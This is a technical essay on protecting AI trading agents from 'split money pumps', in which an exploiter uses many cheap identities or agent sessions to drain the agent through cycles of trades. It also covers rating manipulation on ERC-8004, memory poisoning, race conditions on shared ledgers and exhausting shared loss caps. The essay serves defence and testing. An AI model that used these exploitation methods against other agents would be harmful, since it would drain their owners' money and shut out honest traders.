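Their example uses prices from 2013 and 2014, so the ratios matter more than the amounts. A code for a single account cost 14 cents, and setting up the account cost another 0.57 cents. A SIM card cost between 14 and 42 cents, and they assume each card could verify five accounts. An exploiter who used SIM cards paid between 3.4 and 9 cents an account, while a defender who priced each account separately would have estimated 14.6 cents. The cheapest accounts on the market sold for 8.5 cents, which is consistent with the SIM card figures.

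Raising the price of an identity can make matters worse. In the case of the 42-cent SIM card, charging an extra cent for single codes affects only honest users, because the exploiter buys SIM cards instead. Limiting each number to three accounts works better. Each account on a SIM card then costs at least 14 cents, the same as a code, so putting several accounts on one number saves nothing, and someone who wants one account pays no more than before. But the limit burdens people who have a good reason to keep more than three accounts on one number.

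### What Douceur proved

Douceur's 2002 result shows that, in almost any realistic setting, an agent cannot test for itself whether Pat and Quinn are different parties and has to rely on phone companies or other issuers.

His model assumes easier conditions for the defender than the internet provides. Every message from an honest party reaches every other honest party within a fixed time, and nobody can break the encryption. A party that meets a stranger can either test the stranger directly or accept the word of identities it already trusts.

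A direct test has to set a task that two parties could do and one could not. In Douceur's main example, the tester picks a large random number, and the stranger has to find two more numbers such that hashing all three together with a standard hash function gives a result ending in a set number of zeros. Each extra zero doubles the work of solving the puzzle, while checking the answer stays easy.

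The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest party. If that party has a phone and the exploiter has a server a thousand times as powerful, the exploiter can pass as a thousand parties. The tester also has to set all the puzzles at the same time. Otherwise one computer can solve Pat's puzzle, then Quinn's, then Ray's, and so on for any number of identities. But a trading agent meets its partners one after another, and a split pump needs only one of them at a time.

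A storage test can run for longer. The agent gives each partner a large file of random data and keeps asking for pieces of it, so an exploiter has to store a separate file for every identity. This only works if the file takes up most of an honest partner's storage.

Letting trusted identities vouch for new ones does not solve the problem, because if q vouchers are enough, an exploiter who gets q false names accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even a weak exploiter can get several false names accepted if honest parties run their tests at different times. With a hundred honest parties and five vouchers required, it can present a different name to each group of five and get twenty accepted.

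Without a central authority, then, the defence needs three things:

- all parties have nearly equal resources;
- everyone tests every identity at the same time;
- the number of vouchers required is greater than the number of dishonest parties in the whole system.

Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for any large system. He adds that many systems implicitly depend on an authority. For example, some identify a computer by its network address, which a central body allocates.

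His result shows that a test cannot prove two partners are distinct, but a test can still put a price on names. Solving a puzzle uses electricity, so it can still serve as a price c, even if the same exploiter pays it a thousand times. But Maleki and colleagues cite an earlier finding that spammers could use hijacked computers to do the work, so a puzzle hard enough to stop them would also have burdened legitimate email senders.

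### Making newcomers pay

If the agent cannot rely on others to make names expensive, it can offer strangers worse terms. Friedman and Resnick's model shows the minimum loss from such a policy when names are free.

Even though defectors in that model can take new names, full cooperation is possible if everyone threatens to defect forever once anyone defects. But a single accidental defection would then end cooperation permanently. Friedman and Resnick therefore assume that players occasionally make mistakes, and look for rules that still work when they do.

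The proposed rule puts newcomers at a disadvantage. A newcomer cooperates with an established player, who usually defects in return. The established player defects just often enough that nobody gains by cheating and returning under a new identity. Established players in good standing cooperate with one another.

Suppose a share α of the players leaves in each round and newcomers take their places. Where full cooperation would give everyone an average of 1 per round, the dues reduce it to about

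1 − α/(2 − α).

If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average is about 0.95. A typical player stays for ten rounds and loses about half a point out of ten.

They then prove that no other rule does significantly better, provided that fewer than 30% of players leave each round, mistakes are rare, and the population is large enough that someone makes a mistake in nearly every round. The proof uses the fact that a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 instead of 1 and can come back as a newcomer in the next round. Under any rule, established players must therefore expect to do enough better than newcomers to make defecting and returning unattractive.

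The second step is to find the least wasteful way to create this gap. If an established player defects against a newcomer who cooperates, the newcomer gets −1 and the established player gets 2. This creates a gap of 3 points and lowers their total to 1, from 2 when both cooperate. If both defect, their total falls to 0 and there is no gap. The best rules must therefore create the gap almost entirely by having established players defect against newcomers who cooperate, as the dues rule does.

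Charging newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated seems fairer, and it helps in a small group. It makes little difference in a large group, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round and newcomers are nearly always charged.

For a trading agent, the dues are the sum d that a new partner gives up first. If the agent caps its loss to each identity at $10, a $10 charge removes the exploiter's profit, but honest strangers have to pay it too. Suppose a hundred of them approach the agent in a year, and ninety want a single trade worth 50 cents to each side. None of the ninety will pay $10 for that, so the agent misses out on $45 in gains, and so do they. The agent's $45 loss is more than the $30 an exploiter could have taken with three false names, but less than the $100 it could have taken with ten.

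A fixed entry fee can also keep out people who would cooperate. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, a dollar matters a hundred times as much to poor players as to wealthy ones. Cheating once is worth about one point, so the fee must be around 100 to deter a wealthy cheat. A poor player can earn only about 10 by cooperating for ten rounds, so that fee keeps them out.

A refundable deposit would cost honest partners much less, but someone has to decide who forfeits it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes that AI agents post a bond before taking on important tasks, and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds that they acted maliciously or negligently. An overseer that judged each trade in a split pump separately would find all three swaps fair and return the bonds.

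### One name per person

Friedman and Resnick's solution restores full cooperation without dues. An intermediary gives each person one certified name per market, and everyone treats uncertified names with suspicion. Someone who cheats under their certified name cannot get another in that market.

The intermediary can certify a name without knowing whose it is. Friedman and Resnick explain the method with an envelope. The applicant writes a new name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. The applicant then opens the envelope and has a certified name that the intermediary has never seen. A blind signature, which is a form of encryption, does the same job electronically.

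This is the central authority that Douceur's result requires. The exploiter would have to find three real people to lend their identities to Pat, Quinn and Ray, so c would become the price of persuading one person to do so.

The method is harder to apply to AI agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that existing ways of proving someone is a unique person rely on their body or social ties. A program has no body, and its owner can easily copy it. Giving each program a certificate would therefore not limit how many identities an owner could have, so the certificate has to belong to the owner.

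### Tying an agent to its owner

*Distributional AGI Safety* would require every agent entering the market to have a cryptographic identity tied to the verified legal identity of the person or company that owns it. The same would apply to any agents that it helps to create. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a technical design in which an owner first passes an identity check using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A blockchain then records the link between the owner's account and each of the owner's agents.

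If the trading agent can see that Pat, Quinn and Ray have the same owner, it can treat their three ledgers as one. The rule that stopped Pat when Pat traded alone then works again, and the agent loses $2 instead of $99. A $10 cap also applies to the owner, however many accounts the owner opens.

An exploiter can still buy an identity that someone else has verified. *SecuritySnack*, a research note from the security company DomainTools, describes a Chinese-language shop that sells TikTok accounts in bulk, including some listed as having already passed real-name registration. Ownership records would link such an account to the person who registered it rather than its current user.

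The owner of a trading agent also cannot introduce such a system alone. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that operate inside one organisation, agents on a shared platform with agreed rules, and agents on the open internet. A platform can require every member to prove who owns its agents. On the open internet, the agent's only option is to refuse partners who offer no proof, which for now may be most of them.

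### What happened with ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain and recording ratings of them. Its registry is open, names are cheap, and nobody has to prove who owns them. It went live on Ethereum in January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May, a total of 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings.

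| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of pushing an agent's rating past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as probable false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

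Ratings are easy to manipulate because almost anyone can rate an agent without having dealt with it. The standard stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get round this by opening another account. One score can also shift an agent's average a lot, because the standard sets no practical limit on a score's size. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero.

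On Base, the typical agent that had received traceable payments had earned 70 cents, about 259 times the cost of changing a rating. These sums are small, but they show that the cost of a false review is unrelated to what it could earn.

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. This is good evidence of a common owner but not proof, since one company could fund accounts for many unrelated customers. Some patterns leave little doubt, though. On Base, one operator funded eighty accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and seventy-nine of them then did nothing more.

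One recommended defense is to limit the influence of each owner rather than each account, by grouping accounts with the same source of money. A trading agent could group its partners in the same way. If one account first funded Pat, Quinn and Ray, the agent could treat them as a single partner unless they showed that they were separate. An exploiter could respond by funding each account separately, which would slightly raise c, the cost of each identity.

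Better ratings would not stop a split pump, even if every review were genuine, because the agent itself would have reason to rate Pat, Quinn and Ray highly.

### Ratings drawn from payments

Payments are harder to fake than reviews, as long as the money goes to someone the exploiter doesn't control. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this to rate sellers. Its data cover 66.1 million payments, worth $6.1 million, made over 157 days through x402, a standard that lets software pay for individual web requests.

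Anduin rates a seller separately for each buyer. It starts from sellers the buyer has already paid, finds their other customers, and looks at whom else those customers have paid. It treats each payment as a pipe whose capacity is the amount paid, and the rating is the largest flow that can get from the buyer to the new seller. Suppose the buyer has paid a known seller $4. One other customer has paid the known seller and the new seller $8 each, and a second customer has paid them $1 each. The new seller's rating is 4, because only $4 can flow out from the buyer.

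An exploiter can pass money between its own accounts for little more than the transaction fees. But to connect those accounts to the buyer, it has to pay sellers that the buyer already uses, and it doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that if it spends m dollars this way, its rating cannot exceed m, however many accounts it has.

The basic version produces many ties, so they also tested an amplified one, which widens the pipes leaving the buyer when several customers support the same new seller. The example above has two such customers, so the $4 pipe counts as $8 and the rating rises to 8. For 813 buyers who later tried a new seller, the amplified version gave first place to the seller the buyer actually chose in 22.8% of cases, about as often as a standard method that counts shared customers. Taking first place for all 813 buyers would have cost an exploiter $8,259, or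 20% of what those buyers had spent, compared with $358 under the standard method.

The protection is weaker for a single rich target. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and an exploiter could have taken first place in that buyer's ranking for $291. New sellers are also at a disadvantage because they have no rating until a customer with the right connections pays them.

The proof assumes that the exploiter owns none of the sellers the buyer has paid, so it would no longer apply after the first leg of a split pump, when the agent has paid Pat $1. The exploiter's other accounts can then pay Pat and Quinn at almost no cost, and each account adds another route from the agent through Pat to Quinn. Quinn's rating grows with the number of accounts in the amplified version. In the basic version, these routes can never add more than the $1 that the agent paid Pat, but that version ranked the right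 seller first for only about 5% of buyers.

### A limit on trust

Ratings help an agent choose a partner but don't limit how much it can lose. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits this loss directly by allowing a payment only when there is enough trust between the two parties to cover it.

Every agent in their system trusts some of the others up to a certain dollar amount. A payment needs a chain of trust from the payer to the payee, or several chains that together cover the amount. While the payment is unresolved, the system reserves that trust so no other payment can use it. If the payer is satisfied, the reserved trust becomes available again, and the payer's direct trust in the payee grows by the amount paid. If the payer complains, the reserved trust disappears.

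Suppose honest agents extend trust to an exploiter's accounts through only two links, each worth $10. The exploiter can open thousands of accounts and have them trust one another without limit, but every payment from an honest agent must still pass through one of the two links, so honest agents can have at most $20 at risk at any moment. In tests with 10,000 false identities, the amount at risk stayed at the limit, whereas it grew 10,000-fold under a policy based on total positive ratings.

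A new seller can buy its first trust by paying a nonrefundable fee of W dollars. In return, it receives trust worth W from one of a few agents that everyone assumes to be honest. The fee makes c equal to F at the start, so an exploiter cannot profit by taking that first payment and disappearing.

The exploiter can profit by staying. Suppose Pat, Quinn and Ray each pay $1 to join, then take the trading agent round its cycle. The first lap returns their $3. The agent is satisfied with each swap and reports this, so the system releases the trust and adds more. The exploiter is in profit from the second lap onwards and $96 ahead after thirty-three laps, before transaction costs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their limit applies to the amount at risk at one moment, not to total losses over time. To cap the total, the agent would have to let trust run out even when trades go well, which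 would also cut off its good suppliers.

The system is cheap to run but can turn away honest trade. Approving a simple payment costs between 4 and 21 cents at the Ethereum prices the paper uses. In a trust network of 1,055 participants built from real Ethereum transactions, only half of the test payments went through, even with the loosest limits reported. The network held too little trust for 44% of the test payments to go through under any limits. In a simulated market of 8,192 agents with many more links, the same loosest limits let every payment through.

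### Honest traders and privacy

All these methods protect an agent from someone who pretends to be several people. They don't help if Pat, Quinn and Ray are the independent dealers described earlier. Ownership records would show that the three are separate, their payment histories would earn them good ratings, and trust in them would grow with every swap.

Tracing owners also takes privacy from people who have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick give the example of online support groups for people with AIDS, who may need to hide their illness from people they know. Traders need privacy too, because a list of a firm's purchases can reveal what it plans to make. Anduin and the funding test for ERC-8004 both depend on a public record of who paid whom, so once a partner is identified, they can be linked to every payment from the same account.

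A trading agent only needs to know whether Pat and Quinn are the same person. Giving each person one certified name per market would let the agent check this without learning who anyone is. How much privacy people lose depends on how broadly each market is defined. If every kind of auction has separate names, a person's dealings in each stay unlinked, but an exploiter can appear as Pat in one and Quinn in the next. Using a single name across all online auctions prevents this, but lets everyone who trades with Pat see everything else Pat has bought there.

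## Keeping one ledger across copies and protecting it from exhaustion

An owner can run many copies of an AI agent, each a separate instance or session. A shop, for example, might start a new session for each customer, with every session spending from the same bank account. If each session remembers only its own trades, an exploiter can spread a pump's trades across sessions as well as names. The owner can prevent this by giving all the copies one ledger, but hostile partners can then attack the ledger.

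### Copies with separate records

Suppose the agent follows the best-balance rule, refusing any trade that would return it to an item with less money than it had with that item before. A single copy loses $2 under this rule. Now suppose each offer is handled by a new session whose record contains only what the owner holds when the session starts.

| Session | Its record | Offer | Answer | Holding afterwards |
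|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: $100 | C for A and $1 | accepts | (C, $99) |
| 2 | C: $99 | B for C and $1 | accepts | (B, $98) |
| 3 | B: $98 | A for B and $1 | accepts | (A, $97) |
| 4 | A: $97 | C for A and $1 | accepts | (C, $96) |

Session 3 has no entry for A, so it has no reason to refuse. Every session applies the rule correctly, yet after ninety-nine sessions the owner has A and $1. If the sessions also keep no record of their partners, Pat can make every trade and the exploiter doesn't need Quinn or Ray.

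Copies that keep running lose less. Once a copy has accepted C and ended with $99, it will not accept C again with less money. If every trade costs a fee, a copy that can hold n different items accepts at most n − 1 trades. With m copies and a fee of f, the total loss is therefore at most

m(n − 1)f.

Three long-running copies can lose $6 because the exploiter can complete the cycle of trades twice by offering each trade to a copy that has no entry for the item. The maximum loss grows with the number of copies, just as it grows with the number of counterparty identities when the agent only caps the fees it pays each partner.

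### How deployed agents divide their memory

According to *Using agent memory*, Anthropic's documentation for its hosted agents, each session starts afresh by default and loses what it has built up when it ends. Developers can attach a memory store, a collection of text files that outlasts the session. Anthropic suggests, as one option, a separate store for each end user.

Other companies also divide memory by user. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* keeps a separate collection of memories for each scope, such as one agent and one user ID. According to AWS's *Memory organization in AgentCore Memory*, AgentCore labels memories by session and by "actor", such as an end user, though a developer can choose a wider grouping that covers everyone. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the memory provider Mem0 tie each user's long-term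 memory to an identifier that other users cannot access.

Keeping a separate memory for each user works well when the user is the agent's owner, since all of the owner's sessions can share it. But if the agent trades with the public, its users are its counterparties, and a memory for each user is a per-partner history, which a split pump defeats.

Some designs promise even stricter separation. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system that keeps separate context and memory for each user, so that nothing one user does can affect how the agent runs for another. A trading agent with this guarantee could not use its records to stop a split pump, because it would have to refuse Ray's offer on account of its trades with Pat and Quinn, which the guarantee forbids.

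### What the copies can share

Keeping customers' histories apart can protect their privacy and limit the spread of bad data. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, warns that shared memory can expose one user's private facts to people who should not see them and spread corrupt data between agents. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists unauthorised leakage and the spread of outdated information among the ways shared memory can fail. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary use can cause leaks even without an attacker. Google Cloud also tells developers to keep memories within regional boundaries where data-protection rules require it.

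A ledger of the owner's holdings avoids most of these problems because it contains nothing about the customers. After two legs of the pump, it has three entries: A with $100, C with $99 and B with $98. This information belongs to the owner, and every copy already acts for the owner, so the copies can share the ledger while keeping each customer's conversations separate. On Anthropic's platform, a developer can do this by attaching one store to many sessions alongside a store for each user.

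The ledger can still reveal a little about other customers. If the agent refuses Ray's offer of A for B and $1, Ray may work out that the owner used to have an A and more money. In a small market, he might guess who has the A now. The agent can limit this leak by refusing without giving a reason, but can't prevent it entirely, because its trades with one partner have to affect how it treats the next.

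A ledger also needs exact and prompt entries, which a general-purpose memory may not provide. Google's Memory Bank uses a language model to pick out the most meaningful information from a conversation. It can do this in the background while the agent keeps working, and developers can set memories to expire. These features are useful for remembering a customer's preferences, but any of them could mean that an entry is missing from the ledger when the next offer arrives.

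Google Cloud also warns of memory poisoning, in which false information gets into an agent's memory. If Ray could persuade a session to write that the owner's best balance with A was $50, he could restart the money pump. The program that carries out trades should therefore write the ledger from actual balances, and the sessions that talk to partners should only be able to read it.

### Two copies that approve trades at once

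A shared ledger can still fail if two copies check it at the same moment. Suppose the owner has two As and $100, and two copies trade one A each. The ledger now treats each pair of goods as an item. The exploiter makes the same offer to both copies at once, and each copy checks only the pair its own trade would produce.

| Offer to both copies | Holding each copy expects | Ledger entry for that pair | Holding after both trades |
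|---|---|---|---|
| C for A and $1 | A, C and $99 | none | C, C and $98 |
| B for C and $1 | B, C and $97 | none | B, B and $96 |
| A for B and $1 | A, B and $95 | none | A, A and $94 |

The owner has two As again, but $94 instead of $100. The rule forbids this, but neither copy checked for it. On the next lap, each copy expects to end with A, C and $93. If the ledger records holdings only after both trades have settled, it still has no entry for A and C, so both copies accept again. After sixteen laps, the owner has two As and $4.

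If the copies take turns, the second copy sees the result of the first copy's trade. The owner then goes from two As and $100 through the other five possible pairs, ending with A, B and $95. Any further $1 swap in the cycle would return the owner to an earlier pair with less money, so both copies refuse, and the owner loses $5 instead of $96.

To take turns, each copy has to check the ledger and write to it in one step. W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026), a draft standard for measuring web advertising, uses a lock for a similar purpose. The browser waits for the lock, takes it, checks its budgets, deducts from them and releases the lock. A trading agent can do the same with its ledger, writing the new holding before it accepts the offer. If the trade falls through, it can correct the entry.

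Anthropic's memory stores also let a program make an update conditional on the stored text being unchanged since the program read it. If both copies try to update the same entry, only one succeeds, and the other must reread the entry and recheck its trade. This works only if each copy waits for its update to succeed before it trades. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says several agents can use a store at once without overwriting each other. Even with that protection, they could still approve trades based on the same old entry.

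A running total of losses needs the same protection. Suppose five copies each read a total of $0, approve a $1 fee and write back a total of $1. The ledger shows a loss of $1 when the owner has lost $5. If this happens ten times, the ledger reaches a $10 cap only after the owner has lost $50.

The owner can avoid a lock by reserving a quota for each copy. With a cap of $10 and five copies, each copy can lose up to $2 without checking with the others. Under the best-balance rule, the owner can divide the goods and money as well as the record. If two copies each start with an A, $50 and their own ledger, each loses at most $2, so together they lose at most $4.

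When a copy's session ends, the next session must take over its record and whatever remains of its quota. Giving each new session another $2 would again let the loss grow with the number of sessions. Fixed quotas can stop a busy copy from trading while other copies have plenty left.

### Using up a shared loss cap

A single cap on losses protects the owner however many copies and names are involved, but hostile partners can use it up before honest ones arrive. Suppose the agent has A and $100, and stops trading for the day once it has paid $10 in fees. In the morning, an exploiter using the names Pat, Quinn and Ray takes it through ten trades, collecting $1 on each, which leaves the agent with C and $90. In the afternoon, an honest dealer, Nora, offers D for C and $1. The owner would have paid $15 for that swap, but the agent has reached its cap and must refuse, so the owner misses a gain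 of $14.

The owner can protect Nora by reserving part of the cap for established partners. For example, the owner might limit all newcomers together to $4 a day, leaving $6 for partners the agent has dealt with for at least a year. Pat, Quinn and Ray can then take only $4 between them as newcomers, and Nora can still trade if she is an established partner. The $4 limit has to be shared by all newcomers, not applied to each one.

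Honest newcomers still lose out once the exploiter has used up the newcomers' share. A patient exploiter can also wait until its identities count as established, though this is harder if each one takes money or effort to create.

A best-balance record stops the pump after $2, which makes the cap harder to exhaust. The owner can then keep the cap for losses the record misses, such as those from goods the exploiter has renamed.

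### Inflating the record with a gift

A reversed payment can leave the best-balance record too high. Suppose the agent has A and $100, and Pat gives it $50 by a card payment he can reverse. The ledger now shows a best balance of $150 with A. Pat then reverses the payment, so the agent has $100 again, but the entry stays at $150.

The agent then pays $1 to swap A for C, which leaves it with $99. Nora offers it A and $5 for C. This is a good trade, since the agent values C only about $1 more than A and would end with A and $104, more than it really had at the start. But the ledger requires at least $150, so the agent refuses. The attack cost Pat nothing. If he had left the $50 with the agent, it could have refused the same trade after the owner withdrew the money and spent it elsewhere.

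To prevent this, the ledger can use a trading balance, which is the money the agent started with, plus what its trades have brought in, minus what they have cost. Gifts, deposits and the owner's withdrawals do not affect it. The entry for A then stays at $100, and the agent accepts Nora's offer.

Pat could disguise his gift as a trade by overpaying for something and then reversing the payment. The agent should therefore leave incoming money out of the trading balance until the payment is final. It must also count every payment it makes to a partner, whatever the partner calls it. Otherwise, Ray could swap A for B at no charge and ask for a separate $1 "donation". Only withdrawals ordered by the owner should be exempt.

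### Big Bird and privacy budgets

Web browsers face a similar problem when they share information with advertisers. A shop wants to know whether people who saw its advertisement later bought something. Under a W3C draft, the browser keeps its own list of the advertisements a person has seen. When the person buys something, the shop's website requests an encrypted report from the browser. A separate service totals the reports from many people and adds random noise, so the shop learns about the group but very little about any one person.

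Differential privacy measures how much such a system can reveal. Let V be everything an observer sees, and let S be any set of possible observations. The system has a privacy loss of at most ε with respect to a record if

|ln(Pr[V ∈ S without the record] / Pr[V ∈ S with the record])| ≤ ε.

If ε is 1, including the record can make an observation at most about 2.7 times more or less likely. Privacy losses from several reports add up, so the browser gives each website a privacy budget for each week's advertisements and deducts from it whenever a report uses those advertisements. Once the budget runs out, the website's reports contain nothing about that week.

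A party with N websites has N privacy budgets of ε each. If it can tell that the same person visited them all, it can combine the information from each site, and that person's total privacy loss can reach Nε. A loss cap for each partner has the same weakness.

*Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) proves that separate budgets can fail even when the websites do not cooperate. Suppose a news site advertises either shoes or hats, depending on which shop bids more, and both shops base their bids on earlier measurements. The shoe shop's results then influence which advertisements people see, so the hat shop's next measurement can reveal something about those results, and the hat shop's budget does not count this leakage. With n other websites, the privacy loss to a single website can reach at least ε + nε′ for some positive ε′.

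Adding a shared limit on top of the separate budgets creates another leak. If other websites send follow-up queries only when their first result is high, high results make the shared limit more likely to run out. A website's operator can then infer something about those results from whether the site's own report gets through.

A single budget for the whole device restores the guarantee because it covers everything the websites learn together, including what one learns through another. Tholoniat and colleagues prove that the total privacy loss for each period's data cannot exceed this budget.

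One recommendation is to make the device-wide budget the foundation of the system, but W3C treats the separate budgets as the main protection and the shared one as a fallback against coordinated attacks. It does so because a shared budget large enough for many websites gives only a weak guarantee. With a budget of 8, for example, including a record could make an observation almost 3,000 times more likely.

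### How quotas protect the shared budget

The shared budget can run out, just as a shared loss cap can. In the default settings for Tholoniat and colleagues' tests, the device has a budget of 8 and each website can use 1, so eight domains can drain it. An attacker can do this with a single visit to its website, which stores advertisements and then redirects the browser through the attacker's other domains, each of which requests a report. Honest shops then get empty reports until a new period begins.

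Limiting the number of requests would not solve this, because many harmless requests use no privacy budget. A limit on how fast websites can use the budget would stop a sudden attack but not a slow one.

Big Bird, the budget manager that Tholoniat and colleagues built, relies on the fact that people normally see an advertisement on one website and buy something on another. One quota limits the budget that websites can use through advertisements on any one site, and a second limits the budget that requests from any one shop's site can use. Big Bird also limits how many domains can take part after a single user action, such as a click. In the tests, the first quota was 2, the second was 1, and the domain limit was two.

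With these settings, an attacker needs at least eight domains acting as shops to drain the budget of 8. Only two domains can take part after each user action, so the attacker also needs at least four genuine user actions. It can register as many domains as it likes, but it still has to attract people and get them to click.

The browser checks every relevant budget and quota together, and deducts nothing if any is too low. This stops an attacker who names all its domains in every request, because one domain with no quota left blocks the whole request. It can also block an honest shop's report if one of the websites that showed its advertisements has run out of quota.

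A browser maker can set the shared budget from normal use. Suppose it expects at most N shops to use one period's data, M websites to show relevant advertisements, and n shops to measure advertisements from any one of those websites. If each shop has a budget of ε and no intermediaries make requests of their own, the shared budget is

max(N, nM) × ε.

For the data that Tholoniat and colleagues used, the estimates N = 4, M = 2 and n = 4 covered 85% of devices. With ε = 1, these estimates give the budget of 8.

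They tested Big Bird on data from the advertising company Criteo, which they expanded to represent 1.4 million devices with 4.6 million ad views and 5.6 million conversions, such as purchases. They then simulated an attacker with 25 domains and the traffic of the ten busiest websites. The table shows the median error in honest advertisers' measurements.

| Budget | No attack | Attacker picks domains at random | Attacker knows every remaining quota |
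|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets only | 5.2% | 5.2% | no shared budget to drain |
| Shared budget without quotas | 5.2% | 48.5% | about 48% |
| Shared budget with Big Bird | 5.2% | about 5.5% | 28.6% |

Big Bird almost eliminates the damage from an attacker that picks domains at random, but a fully informed attacker can still do considerable harm. Tholoniat and colleagues regard the fully informed attacker as a worst case, because a real attacker is unlikely to know the remaining quotas on every device. Allowing only one domain per user action kept the error to 10.0% or less even against this attacker, but would interfere with ordinary links that pass through a second website.

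Adding domains barely changed the error. With a random attacker, it rose from 5.2% with five domains to 6.4% with a hundred, and with a fully informed attacker, it was 29.4% with ten domains and no higher with a hundred. The amount of real traffic to the attacker's domains mattered more. When the informed attacker had the websites ranked 41st to 50th instead of the ten busiest, the error fell from 29.0% to 10.9%.

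The quotas also have to be the right size. When the limit for each website that shows advertisements was cut from 2 to 0.5, it blocked honest reports and raised the error to 14.0% even without an attack. Raising the limit from 2 to 5 let the random attacker push the error to 20.1%. These results come from one advertising company's data, and other companies' traffic might need different limits.

### Applying this to trading losses

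A trading agent's owner can also tie its fee budget to real user actions. The owner can release $1 for fees with each trade they request, instead of making $10 a day available to anyone who approaches the agent. A hostile partner might win that trade and take the dollar, but the owner's next request comes with another dollar, so the exploiter cannot block it. This suits an agent that buys what its owner asks for, but not one that waits for customers, because an exploiter can approach that agent at any time.

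The proofs about non-cooperating websites have no counterpart in trading. A website can receive information through another website without using its own budget, but a cap on Pat's fees does limit what the agent pays Pat. Only the danger of one party having many names carries over to trading.

Privacy loss also can't be reversed, whereas a trading fee may pay for something the owner wants, and later trades may bring the money back. The agent can therefore use a best-balance record to tell a circle of trades from a useful series, but the browser has to count the privacy loss from every report that reveals something.

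Each week, the browser opens a new budget for that week's advertisements, and the budget for the previous week's advertisements stays spent. A trading cap that renews each week, by contrast, puts the same bank account at risk again.

Browsers can also hide when a budget has run out by always sending the website an encrypted report, whether or not it contains any data. But a trading partner knows when the agent has refused, so an exploiter can make small offers to find out whether the agent has reached its cap.

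W3C does not require a person's browsers to share a budget, so someone with a phone and a laptop may have two. This may be tolerable because people seldom add another browser. A trading agent's owner should be more careful about separate budgets, because an exploiter may be able to start a new session just by opening another conversation.

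## Testing an agent against split money pumps

An owner can check an agent's defences by running a split money pump on it with test money and accounts the owner controls. The owner first finds a preference cycle among the goods the agent trades and measures how much the agent will pay for each trade in the cycle, then runs the pump with different partners and different records. The owner should count the good trades the agent refuses as well as the money it loses, because an agent can avoid all losses by refusing every offer.

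### Telling a cycle from noise

A language model may answer the same question differently in two sessions, so three answers that form a cycle are weak evidence that its preferences are cyclic. An agent that tossed a coin for each of the three comparisons would seem to have cyclic preferences a quarter of the time, because two of the eight equally likely results are cycles.

The owner should therefore ask each question many times, in a new session each time so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Suppose the owner asks about each pair in twenty sessions, and the agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A at least sixteen times each. Any ranking of the three items contradicts at least one of these answers, so an agent with a consistent but noisy ranking would give that answer no more than half the time. The chance of it giving that answer in sixteen or more of the twenty sessions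 is at most 0.6%.

That calculation applies to three items chosen in advance. Fifty items make 19,600 groups of three, so noise alone could produce some apparent cycles even if each one is very unlikely. An owner who searches a large catalogue should retest each apparent cycle in a second round of sessions.

The wording of a question and the order of the options can also affect the answer. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, controlled for both. They had seven open-weight models compare items within four sets of fifty: jokes, people in moral dilemmas, cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. Every pair appeared in both orders and in four wordings, with random labels for the two options.

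They then tested a condition that choices from any single noisy ranking should meet. Write p(A, B) for how often a model picks A over B. If p(A, B) and p(B, C) are both at least one half, then

p(A, C) ≥ max(p(A, B), p(B, C)).

In nearly every case, the models broke this condition by more than chance would explain. They still did so when the comparison covered only one wording and one order. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

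A model can fail this test without having a preference cycle. If it picks A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, it fails but still favours A over C. An owner looking for a pump should check whether the model picks C over A more than half the time.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers come from several consistent rankings, with different ones showing up at different times. They offer the rankings as a way to predict answers, not as an account of how the models work. Suppose an agent ranks the items A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. It then picks A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. If the agent kept to one ranking within each session, its choices in a session would never form a cycle, but an exploiter could still pump it by opening a new session for each trade. The owner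 should therefore test the agent with all three questions in one session and also with one question per session.

The result may not carry over from one kind of good to another, so the test should use goods that the agent will trade in practice. One ranking was enough to explain Gemma 4 31B's answers about moral dilemmas, but it took about three to explain its answers about jokes.

An agent that makes random mistakes can lose money this way even if its preferences contain no cycle. Suppose an agent ranks A above B and B above C, but one time in ten it mistakenly agrees to trade A and $1 for C. An exploiter can repeat that offer under new names until the agent accepts, which takes ten attempts on average. The exploiter can then trade it B for C and $1, and A for B and $1. The agent ends up with A again and has lost $3, the same amount an agent with cyclic preferences would lose.

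A best-balance record limits the loss to $2 whether the agent's preferences are noisy or cyclic, but repairing those preferences takes different changes. A noisy agent may only need to settle on one value for each good and reuse it, whereas an agent with a real cycle has to give up a preference.

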